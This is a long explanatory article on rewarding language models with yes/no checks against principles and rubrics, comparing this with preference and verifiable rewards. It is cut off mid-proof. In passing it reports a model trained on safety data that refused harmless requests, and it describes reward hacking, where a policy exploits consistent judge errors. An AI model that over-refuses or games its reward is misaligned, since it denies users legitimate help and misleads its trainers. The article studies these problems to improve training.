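# Grading AI responses with yes/no checks against many principles: reliability, validation and comparison with verifiable rewards

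## What verifiable rewards offer and what yes/no grading promises

Developers train a large language model in stages. First, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text. In later stages, it writes responses to prompts, each response receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-reward ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy.

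For an arithmetic problem with a known answer, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the policy's answer with the right one. No such program exists for a letter to a landlord or an explanation of a medicine leaflet, and for work like this developers have mostly asked people which of two responses they prefer. Yes/no grading is a newer method. A second language model, the judge, answers a series of small questions about the response ("Are the facts accurate?", "Does it avoid repetition?"), and developers compute the reward from its answers. Supporters hope this will make scores for open-ended writing nearly as clear as scores for arithmetic.

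### How a reward changes a model

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common algorithm for the adjustment, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and GRPO compares them.

Take a prompt from a textbook on the subject, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: what is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? Suppose the policy writes four responses. One ends in 77, which is correct. Another counts 1 as a prime and arrives at 78, another forgets the 2 and gets 75, and the last stops at 17 and gets 58. A program pulls out each final number and returns the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO turns each reward into an "advantage", for which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula:

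advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes every token (word or piece of a word) of the correct response slightly more probable given that prompt, and those of the other three slightly less. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting far from the starting model limit how much one batch of responses can change the model. The cycle repeats with both new and previously used prompts.

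Only differences in reward within the group affect training. If all four responses had ended in 77, or none had, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. GRPO also takes the rewards as given, so a reward that favoured long answers would train the policy to write longer answers as efficiently as this one trains it to add primes.

### Preferences and verifiable rewards

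Human preferences enter training through a reward model, which is a language model that outputs a score for a response. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Developers collect many thousands of such choices and fit the reward model so that its scores predict them. The usual choice is a Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends on the difference between the two scores:

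P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The formula gives A a 73% chance of winning when the scores are 2 and 1, and the same chance when they are −14.5 and −15.5. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparisons can identify only differences between scores. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt would leave the model's fit to the data unchanged, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

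The strength of preferences is that people can compare two responses, such as explanations of opportunity cost (Lambert's example), without anyone having defined a correct one. The comparison covers clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness all at once. The weakness is that nobody records which of these decided it. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes two resulting problems at OpenAI. When users wrote about self-harm, some annotators favoured responses that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. The first model that the team trained on human safety data also refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The instructions had not asked for that, but the comparisons contained too few examples in which a refusal of a harmless request ranked low, and a reward model fitted to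 comparisons learns only from them.

Verifiable rewards replace the reward model with a deterministic function. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", this function compares the final answer with a known one, runs a program against tests, or checks that a response obeys an instruction precise enough for code to confirm. Anyone reading the training log can tell what a reward of 1 means; on a math problem, for example, it means that the final number matched the known answer. But the method covers only tasks for which someone has the answer, or a test for it, in advance, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot.

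### One response, five checks

An invented example shows what yes/no grading adds. A user asks how much paracetamol an adult may take for a headache, and the policy responds: "Paracetamol is a good choice for a headache. An adult can take one or two 500 mg tablets every four to six hours. It usually starts to work within an hour, and it is a good choice for most headaches."

A judge that has to give an overall judgement might award this 7 out of 10. With five questions to answer, the same judge might return these verdicts:

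| Check | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Are the facts accurate? | principle | yes |
| Is the language clear? | principle | yes |
| Does it avoid repetition? | principle | no |
| Does it state the maximum daily dose? | criterion | no |
| Does it warn that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol? | criterion | no |

With equal weights, the response scores 2 out of 5. This is lower than the overall judgement, but the more useful difference is that a reader can dispute the score item by item. A response that gave the maximum dose but got the interval wrong could also have received a 7.

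The accuracy verdict is the least certain. Each sentence of the response is true on its own, but an adult who took two tablets every four hours around the clock would take 6 grams a day, and the usual limit is 4 grams, so a strict judge could reasonably answer no. The question about the maximum daily dose leaves much less room for disagreement, because the response either includes the figure or doesn't.

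The table mixes two kinds of check. A principle is a general standard, such as clarity or accuracy, that fits almost any response. A criterion is a requirement written for one prompt, and a rubric is the list of criteria for that prompt, often with weights. In practice, the two kinds overlap. Lambert reprints a rubric for a user who wants ideas for a museum exhibit of mysterious ancient objects. It includes a requirement for exactly five distinct artifacts, which makes sense only for that prompt, and one for precision and clarity without irrelevant details, which could apply to almost any prompt.

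The same list of principles can be reused for every prompt, but criteria have to be written for each one, usually by another language model. There is some evidence that this extra work improves results. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions and found that one fixed list of generic checks (concise, correct and so on) did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Their explanation is that a generic list misses the requirements and typical mistakes specific to a question. The paracetamol response, for example, would do rather well on a generic list.

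### What "checkable" means

Gunjal and colleagues also observe that a verifiable reward is formally a special case of a rubric. A rubric with a single criterion, a weight of 1 and the check "the answer matches the known answer" gives the ordinary exact-match reward. The algebra is correct, but it leaves out a difference in evaluation. A program evaluates the exact-match check, while rubric checks in general are evaluated by a language model, whose verdict is closer to an opinion.

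To see how much survives that change, it helps to break checkability into four properties:

- a stated standard;
- repeatable verdicts;
- error rates that someone can measure against an independent answer;
- verdicts that stay accurate while a policy trains on them.

This is a working breakdown, not an established definition. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists four properties of a good rubric that only partly overlap with it: explicitness, structuredness, decomposability and verifiability. The survey calls a rubric verifiable if its criteria are designed for independent and reproducible evaluation. This is a property of the design, so a judge can still apply a well-designed criterion incorrectly.

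An exact-match mathematics reward does well on all four counts, though not perfectly. Its standard can be stated in one line, such as "the final number equals 77". The standard covers only the answer, so a policy that writes nonsense and then guesses 77 gets the full reward. Its verdicts repeat exactly because comparing two strings involves no chance. Its error rate is measurable because whether an answer is correct does not depend on the program that checks it. A mathematician could read a few hundred responses and count how often the program rejected a correct one, for instance because the response spelled out "seventy-seven".

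The exact-match reward also stays reliable during training. Lambert reports that most set-ups for mathematics and code do not use a learned reward model, because over-optimisation is not much of a problem there. A model cannot earn the reward by rewording a wrong number. Tests for code are slightly easier to exploit. Lambert's sample tests for a Fibonacci function check three values, so a function that only looked up those three would pass.

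Repeatability is the easiest of the four properties to get, and it is easy to overrate. A Bradley-Terry reward model is also repeatable, since it always gives the same response the same score. Lambert's rule of thumb for training feedback is that data from people is noisy but has little bias, while data from AI models has little noise but a lot of bias. If that holds for yes/no verdicts, a judge may be wrong in the same way every time. Random errors partly average out over many responses, but a policy can learn to produce whatever triggers a consistent error. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure.

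So yes/no grading comes with a stated standard more or less by design, although "clarity" is a much looser standard than "77". The other properties depend on the particular judge and questions, so only measurement can establish them.

### From a safety checklist to a thousand principles

Yes/no grading came into reinforcement learning largely through safety work. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, had a language model compare responses using written principles, but these were broad. Mu and colleagues quote the guideline "choose the response that is less harmful" and object that it leaves the model to decide what harmful means. Their method, Rule-Based Rewards, splits a safety policy into narrow propositions, such as that the response contains a short apology, states that the model cannot comply, or uses judgemental language about the user. A grading model estimates the probability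 that each proposition is true. The reward is a weighted sum of 18 to 23 such features, depending on whether the right behaviour is a flat refusal, a gentle refusal or an answer, and it is added to the score from an ordinary reward model. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI has used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

The OpenAI team split the policy because they had noticed that language models classify more accurately when the question is specific (does this text contain an apology?) than when they must rate a response against a long policy. Accurate grading still required a strong model. On 518 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, the largest grading model judged the propositions correctly 93.6% of the time on average. A model built with roughly 0.5% as much computing power was correct 74.8% of the time, and the smallest only 43.8%.

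The model trained with Rule-Based Rewards achieved an F1 score of 97.1, against 91.7 for a model trained on human safety data. F1 here combines how often a model avoids unsafe content with how often it avoids refusing harmless requests. In the human evaluation, the model trained on human data produced no unsafe content but refused about 15% of harmless requests. The model trained with Rule-Based Rewards was slightly less safe, avoiding unsafe content 97.3% of the time, but refused only 3% of harmless requests. A third model, trained without safety data, had an F1 of 95.8, so the gain over using no safety data was modest.

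These were about as easy as checks on prose can be, since telling whether a response contains an apology is nearly as simple as telling whether it ends in 77. Later work went beyond such easy checks in two ways. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a new rubric of 7 to 20 items for every prompt. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used people's written comments on responses to extract 1,414 different principles, from "clarity" to "avoidance of repetition". They estimated that earlier yes/no work in safety and mathematics had used about ten.

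### The claim of Binary Flexible Feedback

Wang and colleagues make the most ambitious case for yes/no grading in a paper published in September 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In their method, Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback, a grader is given a prompt, a response and a principle, and decides whether the response fulfils the principle. They rate the method against the two older sources of reward as follows.

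| Source of reward | Wide coverage | Interpretability | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | good | poor | poor | good |
| Verifiable rewards | poor | good | good | poor |
| Binary Flexible Feedback | good | good | good | good |

The argument for coverage is that a principle can name anything people value in a response. On interpretability, Wang and colleagues contrast a yes or no on a named principle with a Bradley-Terry score such as −14.5, which can be interpreted only by comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt and comes without an explanation. The contrast is fair in that "Clarity: no" identifies the standard, but the verdict doesn't show what the judge found unclear. The faster of the paper's two judges outputs a single word, so it provides no reasoning to inspect.

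Precision is the share of rewarded responses that deserve the reward, and a false yes (a yes for a response that fails the check) lowers it. Recall is the share of deserving responses that get the reward, and a false no lowers it. Wang and colleagues rate human preferences as poor on precision because reward models give high scores for features such as length or agreement with the user's beliefs. They rate verifiable rewards as poor on recall because a program may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" where the answer key has "3 hours".

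Binary Flexible Feedback is meant to avoid both faults. Naming one principle gives the judge a single feature to check, which should leave less room for irrelevant ones. Because the judge starts out as a general language model, it can already treat 180 minutes and 3 hours as equal.

Both steps are plausible, but neither is certain. A judge asked "Is this clear?" may still favour longer responses, because the wording of a question doesn't guarantee that the judge answers it. A judge that accepts unfamiliar forms of a right answer, such as "180 minutes", is also more likely to accept a wrong answer that resembles a right one, so recall would rise but precision would fall. The ratings in the table rest on this kind of reasoning, whereas the paper's main tests measure how often its judges score the better of two responses higher.

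The paper gives a reason for each of the three design choices behind this format. It supports naming principles with the example of internet votes. On some Reddit forums the most popular comment is the funniest, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the most correct. If a model learns from votes without information about which standard applied, its training target is unclear. Methods that label a response simply good or bad have the same problem, because the label reflects an unknown mixture of standards.

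The generic list in *Rubrics as Rewards* performed poorly, but Gunjal and colleagues applied the same checks to every prompt. Wang and colleagues also use generally worded principles, but they pair each training example with a principle that human reviewers raised about a response to that prompt. The fixed list's poor result therefore does not directly apply to their method, although a principle like "completeness" still does not specify the maximum daily dose.

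The paper grades single responses rather than pairs because people mostly comment on one thing at a time, as when a restaurant review describes one restaurant. Grading one response at a time also removes position bias, the tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second. The paper reports this bias in RewardAnything-8B, another group's judge that compares responses side by side. On one benchmark, it got 77.1% of items right when the better response came first, 65.1% when it came second, and 62.6% when it had to be right in both orders.

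The remaining choice is to use yes/no labels instead of a five-point scale. People disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and Wang and colleagues argue that this problem is worse for a single principle, because telling "concise" from "very concise" is harder than telling "concise" from "not concise". They had a language model read the human comments and mark each principle as fulfilled, partly fulfilled or not fulfilled, and it chose "partly" for 13.8%. They discarded those cases and took the low figure as a sign that two values suit most principles. That may be right, but the discarded cases are the borderline ones, and a judge used in training must give a verdict on every response. That includes the paracetamol response, in which each sentence is true but the advice as a whole could lead to an overdose.

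## Finding the principles to grade against

A training run needs thousands of checks like the five on the paracetamol response. Developers extract them from comments people have already written about responses, pay experts to write them for each prompt, or have a language model write them. Comments mostly yield general principles, and each comes with a person's verdict. Experts and models can write checks that fit one prompt closely, but a judge still has to apply them.

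### Turning a comment into a check

Wang and colleagues used comments. They started from HelpSteer3-Feedback, an open NVIDIA dataset of 40,821 samples, each with a prompt, two responses and up to three comments on each response. More than 7,000 people wrote the comments, which are between 50 and 250 words long. Suppose one of them had written this about the paracetamol response:

> The response is mostly helpful. The dose is correct and the wording is easy to follow, but the response needlessly repeats that paracetamol is a good choice. It covers safety only partly, because it gives the interval between doses but leaves out the daily maximum.

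A language model, DeepSeek V3, reads the comment and lists the principles in it. For each principle, it must quote the supporting words and then record yes, no or partially. It doesn't see the prompt or the response, so it reports the annotator's opinion rather than forming its own. Wang and colleagues gave it no worked examples because, in early trials, examples strongly biased which principles it listed.

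For the invented comment, the list might look like this. The last column shows what the later filters do with each entry.

| Principle | Quoted words | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| politeness | "a warm and friendly tone" | yes | dropped: no such words in the comment |
| helpfulness | "mostly helpful" | yes | dropped: an overall judgement |
| coverage of safety | "covers safety only to some extent" | partially | dropped: neither yes nor no |
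| clarity | "the wording is easy to follow" | yes | dropped: only one other annotator raised it |
| avoidance of repetition | "says twice that paracetamol is a good choice" | no | dropped: only one other annotator raised it |
| accuracy | "The dose is correct" | yes | kept |

The model made up the principle about politeness. In spot checks, Wang and colleagues noticed that it often invented principles when it did not have to cite evidence, so they ask for a quotation. A string-matching program finds the passage in the comment that best matches the quotation and scores the similarity from 0 to 100. Quotations must score above 60 to pass, which allows for small changes in wording. This filter removed just 2.2% of the principles. It checks only whether the quotation appears in the comment, so a real quotation attached to the wrong principle would still pass.

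The team drops helpfulness because it describes the whole response. Every comment in the dataset opens with some version of "The response is ... helpful", so helpfulness made up 4.5% of the raw list. Next, the team drops the 13.8% marked "partially". In the example, this removes the point about the missing daily maximum, the most important thing the annotator noticed.

The final filter requires agreement between annotators, who may use different words for the same thing. An embedding model converts each principle into a long list of numbers, in such a way that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

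similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Identical phrases have a similarity of 1. A principle is kept only if every other annotator of that response named at least one principle whose similarity to it is above 0.8. The team chose this threshold so that synonyms would match. Suppose the second annotator mentioned correctness and clarity, and the third mentioned accuracy of information and repetition. Accuracy then has a match in both of the other comments, while clarity and repetition each have a match in only one.

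The six entries have become a single training sample: the prompt, the response, the principle "accuracy" and the verdict "yes". Accuracy was the least certain verdict on this response, yet three people without medical training could easily agree on the yes. The agreement rule that Wang and colleagues describe covers only the principles. They don't say what happens when annotators all mention accuracy but disagree about whether the response has it.

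### What survives the filters

Over the whole dataset, the number of principles fell from about 1.2 million to about 100,000. Most of this reduction came from the agreement filter, which removed roughly nine in ten of the principles that reached it. The remaining 100,000 include matching principles from three annotators. Counting each set of matches once leaves about 33,000 principles, in 1,414 distinct wordings.

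Wang and colleagues report that an average of 1.27 principles survive per comment, but this figure probably leaves out comments with no surviving principles. The dataset could contain up to 244,926 comments (40,821 samples, two responses each, three comments per response), and 100,000 principles across that many comments would average only 0.4 per comment. If every response did have three comments, about two-thirds of the comments contributed no principles.

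The team accepted these losses on purpose, because they had principles to spare and would rather lose good ones than train a judge on one person's odd opinion. That seems reasonable for removing noise, but the filter also tends to remove details that only the most careful reader noticed. Three annotators are much more likely to agree on something general, such as clarity, than on a particular omission, such as the warning about cold remedies. Consistent with this, the most common words in the surviving list are clarity, accuracy and relevance, and 55% of the principles are a single word.

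Each training sample carries one principle. When Wang and colleagues train a policy, it writes several responses to a prompt without seeing the principle, and the judge grades them all on that principle alone. On the paracetamol prompt, the principle would be accuracy, so a response that repeated itself five times would not be graded down for it. Repetition would count only on other prompts, where the annotators had agreed about it. The method therefore uses more than a thousand principles across the dataset but very few on any one response. Developers who want several verdicts on the same response, as in the paracetamol table, usually write a list for each prompt.

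### Lists written by experts

The best-known expert-written lists are in HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. HealthBench reports that 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation.

Experts know what a response ought to contain, even if no response they have seen contains it. A physician who has treated accidental overdoses would probably think of cold remedies when reading the paracetamol response, while an ordinary reader might find it clear and correct without ever thinking of them.

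The disadvantage of having experts write the criteria is the labour, which Chen and colleagues call prohibitively expensive, though they give no figure. If each HealthBench criterion took five minutes (an assumption for scale), the physicians would have spent about 4,000 hours on 5,000 conversations, and training sets are often many times larger. One compromise in their survey is for a language model to draft a rubric and experts to correct it once before model judges apply it at scale.

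### Lists written by a language model

Gunjal and colleagues had models write rubrics from reference answers, using GPT-4o for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about 20,000 scientific ones. The rubrics averaged 7.5 items, close to the minimum of seven. The medical set alone has about 155,000 criteria, more than three times as many as the HealthBench physicians wrote.

Each item has a short title, a one-sentence description, a weight and one of four labels. Essential items are facts or safety checks without which the response is invalid. Important items cover reasoning and completeness, optional ones cover style or extra depth, and pitfalls are common mistakes. The description must make sense to someone who doesn't know the field. For example, an item could require the response to identify non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive test for stones in the ureter. "Names the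 right scan" would be unacceptable because the judge would have to know which scan is right.

In one published example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (excess acid in the blood) should get in the first four hours. The standard formula in the reference answer gives 780 milliequivalents, but the answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction is dangerous. The model turned this into seven items, of which the two essential ones are applying the formula and recommending about 150. These two are nearly as easy to check as an exact-match answer in mathematics, but they are only as good as the reference, since a response that argued well for a different starting dose would fail an essential item.

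Another example shows that a reference answer sometimes contributes little. The question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" might affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. The model still produced seven items, only one of which checks for that fact. Another, labelled important, requires the response to explain how immulcifiers modify solubility. The word seems to be a garbled "emulsifiers", and the model copied it into the item without comment. A response that pointed out the error could score lower than one that made up an explanation.

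Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that a yes is always good. But they instructed the model to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and one pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks". If a judge takes that wording literally, a yes means that the response has the fault.

Reference answers still appear to help. When the team trained policies on HealthBench prompts, the policies scored 35.9% with rubrics written using a reference answer, 32.0% with rubrics written without one, and 34.8% with the physicians' own rubrics. A good reference answer may still need an expert to write or approve it.

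Most everyday prompts have no reference answer. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tried two ways of writing yes/no checklists without one. The direct way is to show a model the prompt and ask for a checklist, but the result tends to restate the prompt. If the prompt asks how much paracetamol an adult may take, the model might write "Does the response state how much paracetamol an adult may take?"

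Their alternative starts with responses of varying quality from four small models, which range from half a billion to seven billion parameters. A much larger model then reads these responses and writes a checklist of all the ways a response to the prompt could fail, giving each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. For example, if a small model leaves out the daily maximum, that omission can prompt the larger model to add a check for it.

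The researchers compared both kinds of checklist by hand on 50 prompts and preferred the ones based on sample responses 56% of the time, against 38% for the direct ones. The two kinds differed most in whether each item tested a single thing (90 against 68). Checklists based on sample responses also scored higher on coverage in the human evaluation (82 against 74), but the direct ones scored higher when GPT-4o evaluated 500 prompts (69 against 65). So it is fairly clear that sample responses help a model write more focused questions, but less clear that they improve coverage.

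With this method, Viswanathan and colleagues built checklists for 130,000 prompts from real conversations. In early experiments, policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added one item to every list. It checks whether the response addresses the request directly, without off-topic material, and whether its tone suits the context. This item is effectively a general principle, and it tests two things at once, which the researchers otherwise tried to avoid. Its addition suggests that general principles are still needed alongside prompt-specific criteria, because a list of details can miss a failure that is obvious from the response as a whole.

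The published figures on quantity and effort are patchy:

| Source of checks | Example | Typical number | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Wang and colleagues | one per training sample | over 7,000 annotators, whose comments already existed |
| Experts | HealthBench | nearly 10 per conversation | 262 physicians |
| Model with a reference answer | Gunjal and colleagues | 7.5 per question | none given for writing |
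| Model with sample responses | Viswanathan and colleagues | 2 to 5 in the printed examples | none given for writing; about four days on eight H100 GPUs for grading |

### Rewriting criteria during training

All of these lists are fixed before training starts, but the policy changes during training. After some time, every response to the paracetamol prompt may state the daily maximum. The check is still good, but under GRPO a check that every response passes provides no training signal.

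Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, replace such criteria as training goes on. They trained a small model to write video scripts, with three to eight criteria per prompt. The judge gives whole-number scores rather than yes or no, but a yes/no check would run into the same problem, and probably sooner, since it has no partial credit. Each time a prompt comes up, the procedure is as follows:

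1. The policy writes eight scripts, and the judge scores each one on every criterion.
2. Any criterion on which all eight scripts got full marks becomes eligible for replacement. Criteria that all eight failed stay, because they may point to something the policy still has to learn.
3. A stronger model compares the eight scripts and writes up to three new criteria about differences that the remaining ones miss.
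4. The judge scores the same eight scripts on the new criteria, and these scores count towards the current update.

For one prompt, all eight scripts for a ghost story contained the required elements, so they all tied with full marks. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the clues. One script kept full marks because its ending did. Another got zero because it revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained. Over 3,336 replacements, the new criteria separated previously tied responses 78.2% of the time.

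In the most successful version, the model wrote new criteria about flaws in the current scripts, and policies trained this way scored 75.8 on average, against 72.0 with fixed lists. By contrast, the trained policy in *Rubrics as Rewards* scored the same with and without the pitfall criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suspected that it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a policy will make. Tian and colleagues' model could identify flaws in eight existing scripts instead of predicting them.

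In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) rewrite criteria to fix a separate problem, loose wording. In one of their examples, a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether this depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit. This mistake is easier to make when the criterion is worded "considers the patient's location" than when it is worded "asks for the patient's location".

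Between stages of training, Fan and Yoon have a model propose clearer wording for one criterion at a time. They accept the new wording only if, on responses kept out of training, it improves the judge's agreement with a separate reference panel by more than a set margin. A separate review must also confirm that the original requirement has not changed. They revised 45.2% of the 10,448 criteria in their HealthBench training set at least once, and the average length rose from 40.8 to 46.3 words. Physicians wrote the original rubrics, so expert authorship evidently did not guarantee wording that a model judge could apply.

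Rubrics also became more specific in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), which trains the rubric-writing model alongside the policy. The share of criteria that were little more than labels fell from 20.9% to 9.9%, while the share that included a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. For a problem about the area of a rectangle, a late version of the rubric specified the exact quadratic that the solution should reach. Such changes bring a check closer to a verifiable reward.

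Rewriting the principles during training also makes the reward curve harder to interpret, because a score of 0.8 in the first week no longer means the same thing as 0.8 in the last. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that when criteria and policy change together, the criteria can drift from their original purpose and the two can reinforce each other's errors.

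Fan and Yoon's review against the original rubric is one defence. *AMARIS* (2026) describes another, which keeps one set of criteria fixed and adapts only a second set. Tian and colleagues' rule has no comparable protection for criteria that the policy has mastered, and it could eventually replace most of the original list. They found that later scripts still met most of the earlier requirements, but a developer would have to keep scoring the retired criteria to know whether that remained true.

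## Testing whether the right principles were found

In the last section's example, the filters reduced a comment on the paracetamol response to the single entry "accuracy: yes". The entry is faithful, since the commenter did call the dose correct, but it is badly incomplete because it omits the commenter's point that the daily maximum was missing. It is also unknown whether responses that earn a yes on accuracy are the ones a pharmacist would want a patient to read. Faithfulness, completeness and prediction of quality need separate tests because a list of principles can do well on one and badly on another.

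### Faithfulness to the comments

Wang and colleagues tested faithfulness with three volunteers. Each volunteer read 126 random samples of a comment and a principle the model had extracted from it, and judged whether the principle and its yes or no answer matched the comment. This took each volunteer less than an hour. The majority agreed with the extraction in 112 of the 126 cases (88.9%).

The usual approximation for a 95% interval around a proportion p, measured on n samples, is:

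p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.889 and n = 126, this gives 0.889 ± 0.055, so the true rate probably lies between 83% and 94%. If that range holds for the roughly 33,000 principles in the final dataset, about 1,850 to 5,500 of them misstate the comment they came from.

The volunteers also disagreed with each other fairly often. Wang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.447, which people conventionally call moderate agreement. Kappa measures how far the agreement between raters exceeds what chance would produce:

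kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Chance agreement is high here because most extractions are good. If each volunteer had approved a random 89% of the samples, any two of them would have agreed 80% of the time (0.89 × 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.11). On that assumption, a kappa of 0.447 means that pairs of volunteers agreed about 89% of the time and that the vote was split on roughly one sample in six. So some of the uncertainty is about what counts as faithful. For example, people could reasonably disagree about whether "the wording is easy to follow" supports the principle "simplicity".

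This audit can't detect points the model overlooked, because it starts from the principles the model extracted. It can't detect mistaken comments either. The volunteers compared each principle with the comment, so if an annotator had wrongly called a dangerous dose correct, "accuracy: yes" would still have passed.

The agreement filter offers some protection against mistaken comments, but it also tends to remove rare principles. Wang and colleagues spot-checked similarity thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 before settling on 0.8. A lower threshold would have kept more principles and a higher one fewer, but the filter favours common principles at all three settings.

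Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of annotators would mention clarity when commenting on the paracetamol response, 5% would mention the warning about cold remedies, and annotators write independently. The probability that all three annotators mention clarity is 0.6³, or about 22%, and the probability that all three mention the warning is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Clarity is therefore 12 times as common as the warning before the filter and about 1,700 times as common after it.

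### Completeness of the list

Finding what is missing from a list of criteria requires writing a second list independently and comparing the two. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *RubricBench* for 1,147 pairs of responses that already had a recorded human preference. Two annotators separately wrote yes/no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their work into a list of 2 to 10 essential items. Language models then had to pick the better response in each pair with no list, a list they had written themselves, or the human list.

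| Judge | No list | Its own list | Human list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges in the experiment were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human lists than with their own. The survey by Chen and colleagues gives the gain as 27%, which is easy to misread because DeepSeek's gain is 27 percentage points, or 47% relative to its starting accuracy.

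The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues chose hard cases, including many in which the worse response was at least one and a half times as long, was better formatted or sounded more confident. This explains why some judges did worse than chance without a list.

The examples show what the models' lists lacked. In one, a user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human list required the response to notice this and ask for the rate. The model's list checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred a response that made up a 3% rate. The gap between human and model criteria was largest on safety prompts, where Gemini 3 Flash picked the better response 91.3% of the time with the human criteria but only 25.3% with criteria from one generation method.

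Zhang and colleagues also matched the lists item by item. Five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the items they produced matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched items hallucinations, which is too harsh because the human lists were short by design, and a sensible criterion that the annotators left out also counts as a hallucination.

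Writing more criteria does not seem to solve the problem. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled lists and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria, compared with 58.0% with a full list of its own. Length is also a poor guide to completeness. In *Rubricon* (2026), which compares ways of generating rubrics, one method averaged about 20 criteria on each of four professional datasets, while the average for the experts' own lists ranged from 7.4 to 30.5.

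A list of criteria can be incomplete even when people wrote it. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examined HealthBench Professional, a benchmark with 525 clinical conversations and 1,135 criteria from physicians. For 89.1% of the conversations, a majority of five language models judged that the criteria left out something the prompt implied. This is not very surprising, since there were only about two criteria per conversation.

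*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports the opposite ranking from RubricBench. On questions that call for long, researched answers, its automatically built rubrics won 70% of their pairwise matches against other rubrics, while human-written ones won 28%. RubricBench's results may be due more to its careful procedure, with two independent authors and a reviewer, than to human authorship.

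A bad list can also make a judge less accurate than no list. Chen and colleagues cite a result from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) on JudgeBench, a benchmark of response pairs that mostly tests correctness. GPT-4o picked the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with a naively generated one. The cited paper's remedy is to split broad criteria into narrower ones, remove those that overlap, and adjust the weights of those that remain correlated. In RubricBench, however, all seven judges did better with their own lists, so it is hard to predict whether a generated list will help or hurt. Developers who test a list should always include a condition without one.

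### Can a fixed list ever be complete?

*CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) proves that for every fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some notion of quality that the list completely fails to predict.

Each of the n criteria on the list assigns a number to any prompt and response: c₁ for the first criterion, c₂ for the second, and so on up to cₙ. True quality, R, also assigns a number to each prompt and response. The developer predicts R from a weighted sum of the criteria plus a constant:

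predicted quality = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ + b

According to the theorem, there is always an R that varies between responses but for which no choice of weights does better than predicting the average every time. The smallest achievable mean squared error therefore equals the variance of R.

The proof treats the criteria as vectors:

1. Subtract from each criterion its average, so that only its variation remains. The covariance of two criteria then plays the role of the dot product of two vectors.
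2. The weighted sums of n criteria fill a space of at most n dimensions.
3. The space of all possible quality functions has more dimensions than that, so it contains a function at right angles to every criterion.
4. A right angle means zero covariance. This function has zero covariance with each criterion, and therefore with every weighted sum of them. Let R be this function.

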